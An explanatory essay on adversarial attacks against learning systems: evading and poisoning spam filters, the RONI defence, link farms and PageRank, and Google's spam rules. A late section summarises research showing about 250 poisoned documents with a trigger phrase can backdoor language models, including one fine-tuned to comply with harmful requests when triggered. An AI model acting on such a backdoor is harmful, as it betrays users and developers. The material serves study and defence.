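A list of good words works on many messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, their other paper of 2005, Lowd and Meek look at the problem of disguising a single one. They start from the message that the spammer would most like to send, xᵃ, and give every change to it a cost. If aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, a changed message x costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

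Let a(x) measure how much the changes made to produce message x reduce its value to the attacker. Removing the product's name would raise a(x) a lot, because it would lose sales. If every change counts as 1, a(x) is the number of words added or removed. The attacker wants the message with the lowest a(x) among those the filter passes. They know one message that passes and one that doesn't, and can send test messages to find out whether the filter passes them.

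Lowd and Meek call this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of filters is ACRE-learnable if some procedure always finds a lowest-cost passing message within a limited number of test messages, or queries. That number may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. If the procedure only guarantees a cost at most k times the lowest, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

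If a linear filter's features can take any value, the attacker can get as close as they like to the least damaging change that gets a message past it. They need to change only one feature, the one with the most weight relative to the damage that changing it does to the message. To find it, they vary each feature in turn and repeatedly halve the interval containing the value at which the filter's decision flips. Each halving takes one query, so ten more queries per feature locate that value about a thousand times as precisely.

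A word is either present or absent, so an attacker can't use binary search on its value. Lowd and Meek prove that if every change to the spam counts equally, the attacker can still find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a message that passes, undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes.

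If three stronger words, worth −2.3 each, are also available, the spam message with nine added words worth −0.8 each can pass with fewer. Removing one of the nine would raise the score to +0.1, which is too high to pass. But the attacker can replace two of them with one strong word, which lowers the score to −1.4, and then remove another weak word and still pass at −0.6. That leaves seven added words. Repeating these two steps reduces the number to five and then to three, with a final score of −0.4. Three is the minimum because no two words would be enough.

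The factor of two comes from the swaps. If some message could pass the filter with fewer than half as many changes as the attacker's, at least one of its changes would have to lower the spam score more than two of the attacker's weakest changes combined, and the attacker would already have replaced those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek tried an improved version of the procedure 1,000 times in each setting on the Hotmail filters, always disguising the same spam message. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack took 23 changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maxent. Using only the 1,000 most common words raised the median number of changes to 34 for naive Bayes and 12 for maxent, but cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000. No attack used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But even 10,000 queries is a lot for one message,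 and a spammer would usually do better with a reusable word list.

In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maxent runs, the attack could not begin because the attacker never found a word that flipped the filter's decision. The attacker could change only the words in the body, and other features outweighed them. Lowd and Meek left these runs out of the figures above. They thought a real attacker could probably succeed by adjusting the subject line or starting from other messages, but the failures suggest that a filter benefits from evidence that edits to the body can't change.

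A sender's reputation is evidence of this kind, although spammers can send from other people's addresses by using hijacked computers, as Storm's owners did. Blacklisting a hijacked computer also blocks its owner's legitimate mail.

### Evading a filter without learning it

Lowd and Meek also proved that, for filters based on the presence or absence of words, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to do it for every filter. An attacker can still find a message that gets through and is close to the one they want to send. Nelson and colleagues extended this work by showing that evading a filter may take far fewer queries than learning the boundary between what it blocks and what it passes.

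Their result covers filters for which either the blocked inputs or the passing ones form a convex set, which contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. Linear filters qualify, and so do some detectors that raise an alarm at anything too far from normal. Learning the boundary of a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. But with cost functions of the kind Lowd and Meek used, finding a passing input with close to the lowest cost takes only a polynomial number of queries.

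Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker wants to know whether a budget of C is enough to get past the filter. They spend all of it on one feature at a time, raising the feature in one query and lowering it in another, which takes 2D queries for D features. If the filter blocks all of these inputs, convexity means it also blocks every way of dividing C among the features, so the attacker needs a bigger budget. If any input gets through, they can try a smaller budget.

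With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries. If the attacker starts out knowing only that the lowest cost lies in a range whose top is 1,024 times its bottom, seven rounds bring them within 10% of it, for at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version, in which the number of queries grows with the number of features times the square root of the number of rounds. This version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method for linear filters. With 1,000 features, no method can guarantee success in fewer than 1,000 queries.

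Unlike spammers, the attacker in this analysis knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of values, and faces a filter that doesn't change during the search. The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures changes to the message. If they use straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, the search can require exponentially many. Nelson and colleagues also admit that their attacker isn't very discreet. All the test messages are variations on the one the attacker wants to send, so a defender who looked through them could work out what that message is.

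### Neural filters and spam written by language models

Many newer filters use neural networks, which can use word order and context instead of adding up a fixed weight for each word. The guarantees for linear and convex filters don't generally apply to them, but an attacker can still send test messages and keep whatever gets past the filter.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six neural filters trained on three public collections of mail, including one that used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Some of their attacks closely resemble the good-word attack, such as inserting a sentence from legitimate mail into a spam message. To choose the words and sentences, they gave a filter one word at a time and recorded the spam probability it returned. This needs only one query per word, but the attacker must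 see the filter's score, which Lowd and Meek's attacker could not. A mail service normally reveals only where it put a message.

Misspelling may work better on neural filters than on older ones. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite tests on naive Bayes and another traditional classifier in which disguising words had limited effect, while adding or replacing words did serious damage. They also cite DeepWordBug, an attack on neural classifiers that changes a few characters. It cut accuracy on one collection of mail from 99% to 40%. A likely reason is that a misspelled word is unknown to the network, so the network loses the evidence the word carried. The same would have been true of an old filter the first time it processed "vi@gra", and retraining may well help here too.

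Such experiments are hard to generalize to a large mail service. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed links and numbers before training, so their filters judge little besides wording, whereas a mail service can also consider the sender and where the links lead. One of their three collections also dates from 2007. They repeat claims that Gmail and Yahoo stop 99.9% of spam, but a figure for all spam is weak evidence of how well those services stop messages carefully adapted to a particular filter.

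Language models have also helped spammers. In 2005 Lowd and Meek rejected detecting padding by looking for lists of unrelated words, because a spammer could hide the list in plausible text, possibly by having a language model write sentences around it. This method was sophisticated at the time, but newer language models have made it easy. A spammer can now work the good words into the sales pitch itself and word every copy differently, which also defeats exact matching.

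Personal filters may also lose some of their protection. The contributor who explained "Berkshire" and "Marriott" said spammers could get around them by replying to something the recipient had posted on a public mailing list and including the original text, because the recipient's own words would get the spam through. He had rarely seen this done, and thought it was poor salesmanship and too expensive compared with sending one message to millions of people. A language model could write a reply that leads naturally from the post to the offer, at a small cost per recipient.

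Hotoğlu and colleagues included machine-written messages, both spam and legitimate, in their tests, and warn that such spam may get past traditional filters. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) looks for weaknesses in filters built on larger models. These filters can recognise an offer in unfamiliar wording, but running a large model on every incoming message takes far more computation than adding up word weights. When most mail is spam, much of that computation goes on messages that a blacklist could have stopped with almost none.

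## Corrupting the mail a spam filter learns from

Retraining helps a filter catch spam padded with innocent words, but it also lets an attacker poison the mail that the filter learns from. Unlike evasion, poisoning has no effect until the filter has learned from the poisoned mail. Padding spam with innocent words is evasion, because it works even on a filter that never retrains.

One message can both evade a filter and corrupt its training data. In the mid-2000s people often used "Bayesian poisoning" to mean padding spam with innocent words, although by this test padding is evasion. But if a padded advertisement reaches the inbox and the user marks it as spam, the retrained filter will treat those words as slightly more suspicious, whether or not the spammer intended that.

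### How a word's score changes

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1. It starts from the formula

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. This is the share of spam containing the word, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate mail. A word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1.

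Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "theodolite" occurs in 5 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam, so its spam score is 0. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the filter learns them as spam. "Theodolite" now occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, or 1.96%, and in 0.1% of legitimate mail, so its score is 1.96 / (1.96 + 0.10), or about 0.95.

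Because a few examples are weak evidence, SpamBayes then pulls each score towards a neutral 0.5. If n training messages contain the word, the smoothed score is

f(w) = [0.5 + n × P(w)] / (1 + n)

Smoothing gives "theodolite" a score of 0.08 before the attack and still about 0.95 after it. It protects words that the filter has seen once or twice, but has little effect against a hundred attack messages.

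The spam scores of common words are harder to raise. If a word occurs in 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages, the same attack raises its unsmoothed score only from 0.17 to 0.23. The attacker therefore does best with rare words, but any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the victim's next legitimate message, so the attack needs a large number of them.

SpamBayes gives a message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5. By default, the filter passes messages scoring up to 0.15, blocks those scoring above 0.9, and labels the rest "unsure". Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, traces the filter's vulnerability to two of its assumptions. It scores each word separately, so an attacker can raise thousands of scores at once without trading one off against another.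 It also ignores the words a message lacks, so the scores of rare words are based on little evidence.

### Sending a whole dictionary

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley turned this weakness into two attacks in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker could write any message text but not choose the headers, and that the filter would learn every attack message as spam. The second assumption doesn't require the victim to make a mistake. The messages are spam, so a user who carefully labels all their mail by hand will give them the label the attacker wants.

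Every message in the dictionary attack contains an entire word list. The researchers tried the 98,568 words of a spell-checker's English dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. They also simulated an "optimal" attack in which each message contains every possible word, though nobody could send such a message. They used mail from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public test collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate messages based on e-mail from the energy company Enron.

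Barreno and colleagues reported further results in 2010 for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. With attack messages making up 1% of the training data, or about ten messages, legitimate mail fared as follows:

| Attack | Delivered | "Unsure" | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
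| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the longer dictionary because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails. The "unsure" column matters too, because the user has to search a second folder for those emails.

With the attacker's share still at 1%, the attacks did somewhat less damage when the inbox was larger. Nelson found that with 10,000 messages in the inbox and 101 from the attacker, the filter misclassified 18% of legitimate mail after the dictionary attack and 37% after the Usenet attack, but still 96% after the optimal attack.

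Counting messages makes these attacks look smaller than they are. In the 2008 experiments, 204 copies of the English dictionary contained about seven times as many words as the 10,000 original messages combined. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 words, so a filter could exclude anything longer from its training data. An attacker can split the dictionary across several messages, as Nelson points out, but each copy would then take 20 messages of 5,000 words. Getting every word into 101 messages would therefore take about 2,000 messages, or 17% of the training data instead of 1%.

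BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and part of SpamAssassin used the same learning method as SpamBayes. SpamAssassin also used hand-written rules, which would probably have reduced the effect of corrupted training mail.

### Blocking one letter

The focused attack aims at a single message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and employees, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. If bids follow a standard template, the contractor can guess more of the text.

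In the 2010 experiments, again at 1% contamination, the target reached the inbox 78% of the time when the attacker had guessed a tenth of its words. That fell to 30% with 30% of the words guessed, and to about 6% with half guessed. At the halfway level, the filter marked most of the messages it stopped as "unsure" instead of blocking them. When the attacker had guessed 90% of the words, none of the targets reached the inbox, and the filter blocked 79% of them outright.

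Earlier results were much weaker. In 2008, 100 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox stopped the target only 32% of the time when the attacker had an even chance of guessing each of its words. Nelson later reported a success rate of over 90% with 101 attack messages and an inbox twice as large. He had changed the experiment to give the attacker exactly half of each target's words, and had excluded targets with 100 words or fewer, against which the attack may well be weaker. He considers the new version more accurate.

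### Rejecting mail that does damage

The Berkeley researchers' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests what each new message does to a filter before letting the real one learn from it. In the 2010 version it works as follows:

1. Start with about 1,000 messages whose labels are known, and set aside 50 of them for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw 100 messages to train on and another 100 to serve as a quiz. Do this three times.
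3. For each new message, train one filter without it and one with it, and compare how many quiz messages they classify correctly. Average the difference over the three draws.
4. Put the 50 calibration messages through the same test, to see how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the new message if it lowers accuracy on either spam or legitimate mail by an unusual amount, meaning that its effect is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

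RONI rejected every dictionary-attack message from the training set, and the share of legitimate mail delivered returned to 95%. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. When there was no attack, this cut the delivery of legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages does a filter more harm than good.

The repeated retraining made training take about a hundred times as long, although Barreno and colleagues had not tried to optimise their program. They also warn that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow the learning that the filter is retrained for. Because RONI tests messages one at a time, a dictionary split into small pieces across separate messages would presumably be harder to catch than a whole one.

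RONI did badly against the focused attack. It caught 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, the target failed to reach the inbox 79% of the time. RONI's test set measures damage to mail like that already received, and the target has not arrived yet. A defender who knew which message was at risk could add it to the test set, but it would be easier to tell the filter to accept it.

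Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's two thresholds to fit its current scores. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but with 1% of its training mail contaminated, it labelled almost all spam "unsure".

### How much corruption any learner can survive

A better formula could withstand these particular attacks, but no formula can withstand an unlimited amount of false data. Kearns and Li proved a limit in 1993. In their model, the attacker controls a share β of the training examples and can give them any content and any label. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error rate is at most ε. In general, the attacker can prevent this whenever

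β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8% of the training data.

A small example shows where the number comes from. Suppose a learner has 10,000 correctly labelled messages, including 500 about watches, all labelled as spam. It can already classify everything except watch mail. The attacker adds 500 watch messages labelled as legitimate, which make up 4.8% of the new total of 10,500. The learner now has 500 watch messages with each label and cannot tell which set is correct. If it picks the wrong label, it will misclassify all watch mail, which is 5% of what it receives.

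At 1% contamination, the limit only rules out guaranteeing an error rate of about 1% or less. With the same 1%, and without any false labels, the optimal dictionary attack kept 95% of legitimate mail out of the inbox, which is nearly half of all mail when half is spam. Most of that damage came from the way SpamBayes counts words. The limit allows for a much sturdier filter, although it doesn't show how to build one.

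### Who wants good mail blocked?

Nelson and colleagues suggest two motives for the attacks on legitimate mail. The contractor's motive is easy to believe, because stopping one letter could win a contract. A spammer, on the other hand, might want to make a filter so unreliable that its user turns it off. This incentive is weaker because a user without a filter sees every spammer's messages, so one spammer would pay to send all the dictionary emails and competitors would share the benefit.

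There is little sign that anyone did this on a large scale. When the Berkeley paper appeared, Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that a technical report had described something very similar in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since. Nelson did find suspicious messages in his colleagues' mail between 2006 and 2010. They were strings of rare words such as "asphyxiate" and "bladderwort", with nothing for sale. He considers them strong evidence of possible attacks, but says they were too few to poison a large commercial filter. They could also have been failed attempts at padding, since the words alone don't show what the sender was trying to do.

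Spammers have a much clearer reason to poison a filter so that it lets spam through. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" and later sends "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The messages contain the same words, so if the filter learns the first as legitimate, it will be more likely to pass the second. Nelson tested a related attack using messages that combined the text of ordinary mail with the headers of the spammer's later messages. Without the attack, SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of that spammer's messages as spam. When attack messages labeled as legitimate made up a little under 10% of the training data, it failed on nearly 90%.

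The false label is hard to get, because users have to mistake the attack messages for real mail. Large webmail services made it easier by letting users report the filter's mistakes, since a spammer can open or steal accounts and send reports from them. *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of these reports, or votes, at a large webmail provider, describes spammers using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes also kept the internet addresses that sent the spam in use for longer.

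Google has described the same kind of attack on Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that spammers thought poisoning was worth trying, but he gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result.

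Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data. He also suggests comparing each new filter with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed, carefully chosen set of messages. That last test resembles RONI's, but it runs once for each new version of the filter instead of once for each message, which makes it practical for a service of Gmail's size. Like RONI, it would miss an attack on a message unlike any in the set.

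His account also shows that people try to get legitimate material blocked, at least outside e-mail. In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down in the app stores, and a post on a black-market forum explained how to use Google against a competitor. Both methods relied on a button that anyone could press and, unlike a dictionary attack, required no knowledge of how the system learned.

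### Poisoned documents in a language model's training data

A language model learns from far more text than a spam filter does, and most of it comes from web pages that anyone can write. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text. If so, bigger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

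*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes experiments that contradict this. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

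The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. It had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model but was no harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. SpamBayes's formula suggests another reason. If a word never occurs in legitimate mail, its unsmoothed score is 1, and ten attack messages bring its smoothed score to 0.95, whether the inbox holds a thousand messages or a billion. Clean text can't dilute the evidence about a word it doesn't contain, and an attacker will choose a trigger that almost nobody else uses. A language model learns very differently, so this is only an analogy.

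Most attackers would gain little from making a model write gibberish. The researchers chose that behavior because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. But an attacker can't reach fine-tuning data just by publishing a web page. The data often comes from contractors, whom the attacker would have to infiltrate, and the researchers note that there has been less research on how feasible this is.

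Further training can also weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

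## Link farms and the ranking of web pages

Long before language models, search engines had to cope with text that anyone could write. Early engines such as AltaVista and Lycos ranked pages mainly by their words, so publishers filled their pages with popular search terms. Google also counted the links pointing to a page. Publishers don't control the links on other people's pages, and Google claimed in its early years that counting links protected its rankings from tampering. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) describes how spammers learned to manufacture links once Google became popular.

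### How PageRank counts links

PageRank, the score behind Google's early rankings, treats a link as a vote for the page it points to. The idea comes from academic research, where a paper that many others cite is probably important. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth most when it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

The formula describes someone who surfs the web at random. With probability c they follow one of the links on the page in front of them, and otherwise they jump to any of the web's N pages. A page's score is the share of their time that they spend on it in the long run:

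r(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × the sum, over all pages q that link to p, of r(q)/L(q)

Here r(p) is the score of page p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and c is usually 0.85. The average page has a score of 1/N, and a page that nobody links to has 0.15/N, which comes from the jumps alone. A page with a score of 10/N and five links adds 0.85 × (10/N)/5, or 1.7/N, to the score of each page it links to.

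Authors who benefit from citations can agree to cite each other, which is a known weakness of citations as a measure of merit. Castillo and Davison point out that the web is even more open to this because making a link takes almost no money or effort.

### What a link farm gains

A link farm is a set of pages created or recruited to link to a target page and raise its rank. Suppose a publisher creates k pages that link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them and to nothing else. No outside page links to the farm. If t is the target's score and b is the score of each of the k pages, then

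b = (1 − c)/N + c × t/k

t = (1 − c)/N + c × k × b

Substituting for b gives t = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N + c²t, and solving for t gives

t = (1 + ck) / (N(1 + c))

With 1,000 pages in the farm and c = 0.85, the target's score is about 460/N, or 460 times the average. To reach the same score without the farm, the target would need links from about 5,400 pages with average scores and ten outgoing links each.

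The farm's 1,001 pages have a total score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, and the links only concentrate 46% of it on the target. But the random jump gives every page a small score even if nothing links to it, so a publisher can raise the target's score by about 0.46/N with each page added to the farm.

A link from outside the farm raises the target's score much more than an extra farm page does. Suppose the link brings the target a score of x. The target passes this to the farm's pages, which return c² of it, then c² of that, and so on. The total is x/(1 − c²), or about 3.6 times x. If a page with a score of 1,000/N has 20 links and one of them goes to the target, x is 42.5/N and the farm turns it into 153/N. The publisher would have to create another 333 pages to gain as much. This gives spammers a reason to post links in blog comments and on other pages that anyone can edit,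 which researchers call hijacked pages.

The calculation is simplified. It treats N as fixed, although the farm adds to it, and assumes that every page on the web has at least one outgoing link. It also assumes that the search engine indexes all 1,000 pages and counts the links from each one separately. A high PageRank doesn't guarantee a high position in the results. Castillo and Davison wrote in 2010 that PageRank was believed to matter little to the final order compared with other factors.

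Link farms can raise their targets' scores by cooperating. Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina studied these spam alliances in 2005. Castillo and Davison cite their finding that a spammer with one target does best to point every available page at it. If there are two targets, each with 1,000 pages linking to it, their owners can link the targets only to each other. The random surfer then goes back and forth between the targets instead of spending every other step on a minor page, and each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N.

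Allied farms can have different owners, but Castillo and Davison note that each owner will take part only if they benefit. By the same formula, if one farm has 1,000 pages and the other has 100, the larger farm's target rises from 460/N to 500/N and the smaller one's from 46/N to 437/N. Both gain, but if both sell kettles, the larger has given up a tenfold lead for a 9% higher score. Alliances therefore make most sense between publishers who aren't competing for the same searches.

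### Web spam and honest promotion

Link farms are one of several kinds of web spam, and each kind resembles something that honest publishers do.

| Practice | What the spammer does | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Link farm | Builds or recruits pages to raise a target's rank | Linking a site's pages so that visitors can find their way around |
| Link exchange | Trades links regardless of merit | Recommending a site that happens to recommend yours |
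| Paid link | Buys a link that counts towards rank | Buying an advertisement whose link is tagged so that it doesn't count |
| Link bomb | Gets many people to link to a page with a chosen phrase | Asking readers to share a page they like |
| Keyword stuffing | Repeats search terms until the text reads unnaturally | Using the words that readers use |
| Cloaking | Shows the search engine one page and visitors another | Giving the search engine the same article without menus and advertisements |

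Permitted and forbidden links often differ in degree or purpose. Google forbids "excessive" link exchanges, for example, without giving a number. Its rule on paid links is clearer. A publisher may sell a link if its code includes the tag "sponsored" or "nofollow", which lets the buyer pay for visitors without buying a higher rank.

People who make link bombs usually want to make a joke or a political point. During the 2004 American presidential election, bloggers linked to George W. Bush's home page with the words "miserable failure", and several search engines returned it as the first result for that phrase. This worked because search engines use the words of a link as evidence of what the linked page is about.

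Perkins's 2001 test, which Castillo and Davison quote, counts a publisher's action as honest if the publisher would do it if search engines did not exist, or if a search engine has permitted it in writing. The first condition resembles Dalvi and colleagues' test for an attack on a spam filter and has the same problem, because it would count testing kettles in order to rise in the results as dishonest. The second condition can allow it, but only by letting the search engine decide what is honest.

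Companies with good websites use these methods too. In 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de and ricoh.de from its index because both used deceptive JavaScript redirects, which sent visitors to a different page as soon as they arrived. Most search engines did not run every script, so they could index text that no visitor would read. Castillo and Davison use the two sites to show that a site can contain both high-quality content and spam. Removing such a site also hurts searchers, since someone who types "BMW" probably wants BMW's site.

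Before search engines took countermeasures, link farms could reach the top of the rankings. Castillo and Davison cite a study that computed PageRank for 100 million pages and found that 11 of the top 20 had reached that position through link manipulation.

### Defences and what they assume

A search engine can make votes more expensive by counting all the pages under one domain name as a single voter. A farm of 1,000 pages on one domain then has one vote, and the publisher must buy 999 more domains to regain the rest. At $5 each, these cost $4,995, almost ten months' income at the $520 a month earned by moving up the results in the earlier example. This defence assumes that a domain has one owner, so thousands of unconnected writers on a blogging service would have to share a vote.

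TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, restricts the random surfer's jumps to a small set of pages that people have picked as trustworthy. Trust spreads from these pages along links and weakens with each step. A farm with no links from outside gets no trust, however many pages it has, because the surfer never reaches them.

TrustRank assumes that good pages rarely link to spam. Castillo and Davison report strong evidence that this is generally true, but one exception is enough to help a farm. The farm still multiplies any trust it receives by 3.6, so spammers have reason to buy or steal links from trusted sites. The choice of starting pages also matters, because TrustRank favours popular topics with large communities.

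Spam mass is the share of a page's PageRank that comes from spam. No search engine knows all the spam pages, so it has to estimate this share from a large core of pages that it believes are good:

spam mass = (PageRank − the part that comes from the good core) / PageRank

In the farm with one good outside link, the target page gets 460/N of its score from the farm's own pages and 153/N from the link, so its spam mass is 460/613, or 75%. A page with the same score but no farm would have a spam mass near zero if the core included the pages that support it. The method's weak point is this dependence on the core, because a legitimate page that gets 80% of its score from sites in a language or field the core leaves out will have an estimated spam mass of 80%. The core therefore needs to be about ten times as large as TrustRank's starting set and much more varied.

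A search engine can also train a classifier on hosts (roughly, websites) that people have labelled as spam or not. The features might include how many words are in the titles, how repetitive the text is and how quickly the host gains links. A host's neighbours also help to classify it, since hosts that link to each other tend to have the same label. In one successful method, the classifier first makes a prediction for every host. The designer then adds the average prediction for each host's neighbours as an extra feature and trains the classifier again.

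This approach depends on the labels, and people often disagree about what is spam. Two studies measured agreement of 0.45 and 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The approach also relies on the stationarity assumption, which spammers break whenever they change how their farms look. Castillo and Davison add that most researchers measured how well their methods detected spam, which does not show that search results improved. A classifier could catch most spam and still miss the few pages that rank high enough for searchers to see.

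### Links aimed at a rival

Under the PageRank formula, a link to a page can't lower its score, though a link from a spammer may add very little. But when a search engine treats bad links as evidence against the page they point to, a competitor can create that evidence, because publishers can't control who links to them.

Suppose an honest kettle page has a score of 100/N, all from the good core. A competitor sets up 1,000 pages that link only to it. Each has a score of 0.15/N and passes on 85% of it, so together they add 127.5/N. The kettle page's spam mass is now 127.5/227.5, or 56%. If the search engine demotes pages whose spam mass is over half, it will demote this one. In the earlier example, a publisher would gain $270 a month by moving from second place to first. The 4chan users who gave CNN's app one-star ratings also used a signal that the victim couldn't control.

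It is much harder to say how often publishers do this to each other, because the links don't show who paid for them and a site owner caught buying links has good reason to blame a competitor.

A search engine can avoid the problem by judging pages on the links they contain, which their authors do control. The BadRank method starts from known spam and follows links backwards, so a page becomes suspect if it links to spam. This catches the pages in a farm, but it can miss a target that links only to reputable sites.

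Another option is to ignore suspicious links instead of penalizing the page they point to. A competitor then can't hurt a page by linking to it from 1,000 others, but publishers who buy links for their own pages risk less. If the links cost $100 a month and would bring in $520 when they work, buying them is profitable as long as they work more than about one time in five. A penalty would deter more of these buyers, but it would also let competitors get a publisher's page penalized by pointing suspicious links at it.

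### Mass-produced pages and borrowed reputations

In March 2024, Google (2024) announced rules against three practices it had seen grow: expired domain abuse, scaled content abuse and site reputation abuse. In expired domain abuse, someone buys a lapsed domain and uses its history to rank pages of little value. Google's example is casino content on a site that used to belong to an elementary school. Treating each domain as a single voter does little to prevent this, because the buyer also gets the honest links that other people made to the school.

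Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google's examples include pages written by generative AI, but the rule doesn't ban AI writing itself, and it also covers useless pages that people are paid to write in bulk. Language models do make such pages much cheaper to produce. The rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which a search engine can't observe, so in practice the search engine has to judge whether the pages offer anything of value.

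Google enforces its policies with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers, who can apply a penalty called a manual action. It also releases updates aimed at spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists one that began in September 2026 and finished in October, weeks after an August update. Frequent updates are a sign of effort, but they don't measure how much spam still gets through. Google's definition of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers.

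Site reputation abuse, often called parasite SEO (search engine optimisation), exploits Google's general assumption that a page, even a new one, is about as good as the rest of its domain. This is sensible when there is little other evidence, and SpamBayes similarly pulls the score of a rare word towards a neutral value. But Google's assumption lets a respected site rent out its reputation. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts an advertiser's page about the "best casinos". The page is unrelated to the rest of the site and is there only because it ranks better than it would on its own domain.

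A site can publish other people's work without breaking the rule. Reviewers consider how much the host controls the content, its design, quality and stated authorship, and whether copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google says it would probably not act against a newspaper's coupon section if the newspaper helped choose the offers and took responsibility for them. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business publication had copied from a seller and that readers couldn't reach from the home page.

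A publisher couldn't avoid a penalty just by moving the pages within its own site. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving them to another directory or subdomain might look like an attempt to get around the rule and lead to broader action.

### The publishers' case and the European investigation

Publishers argued that the rule punished ordinary business. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that news organisations earn money from sponsored sections, product reviews that earn a commission and commercial partnerships, and that a manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight. Publishers also complained that the rule cut their advertising revenue and distorted competition, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). ActMeraki,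 a German media company, filed a complaint in April 2025.

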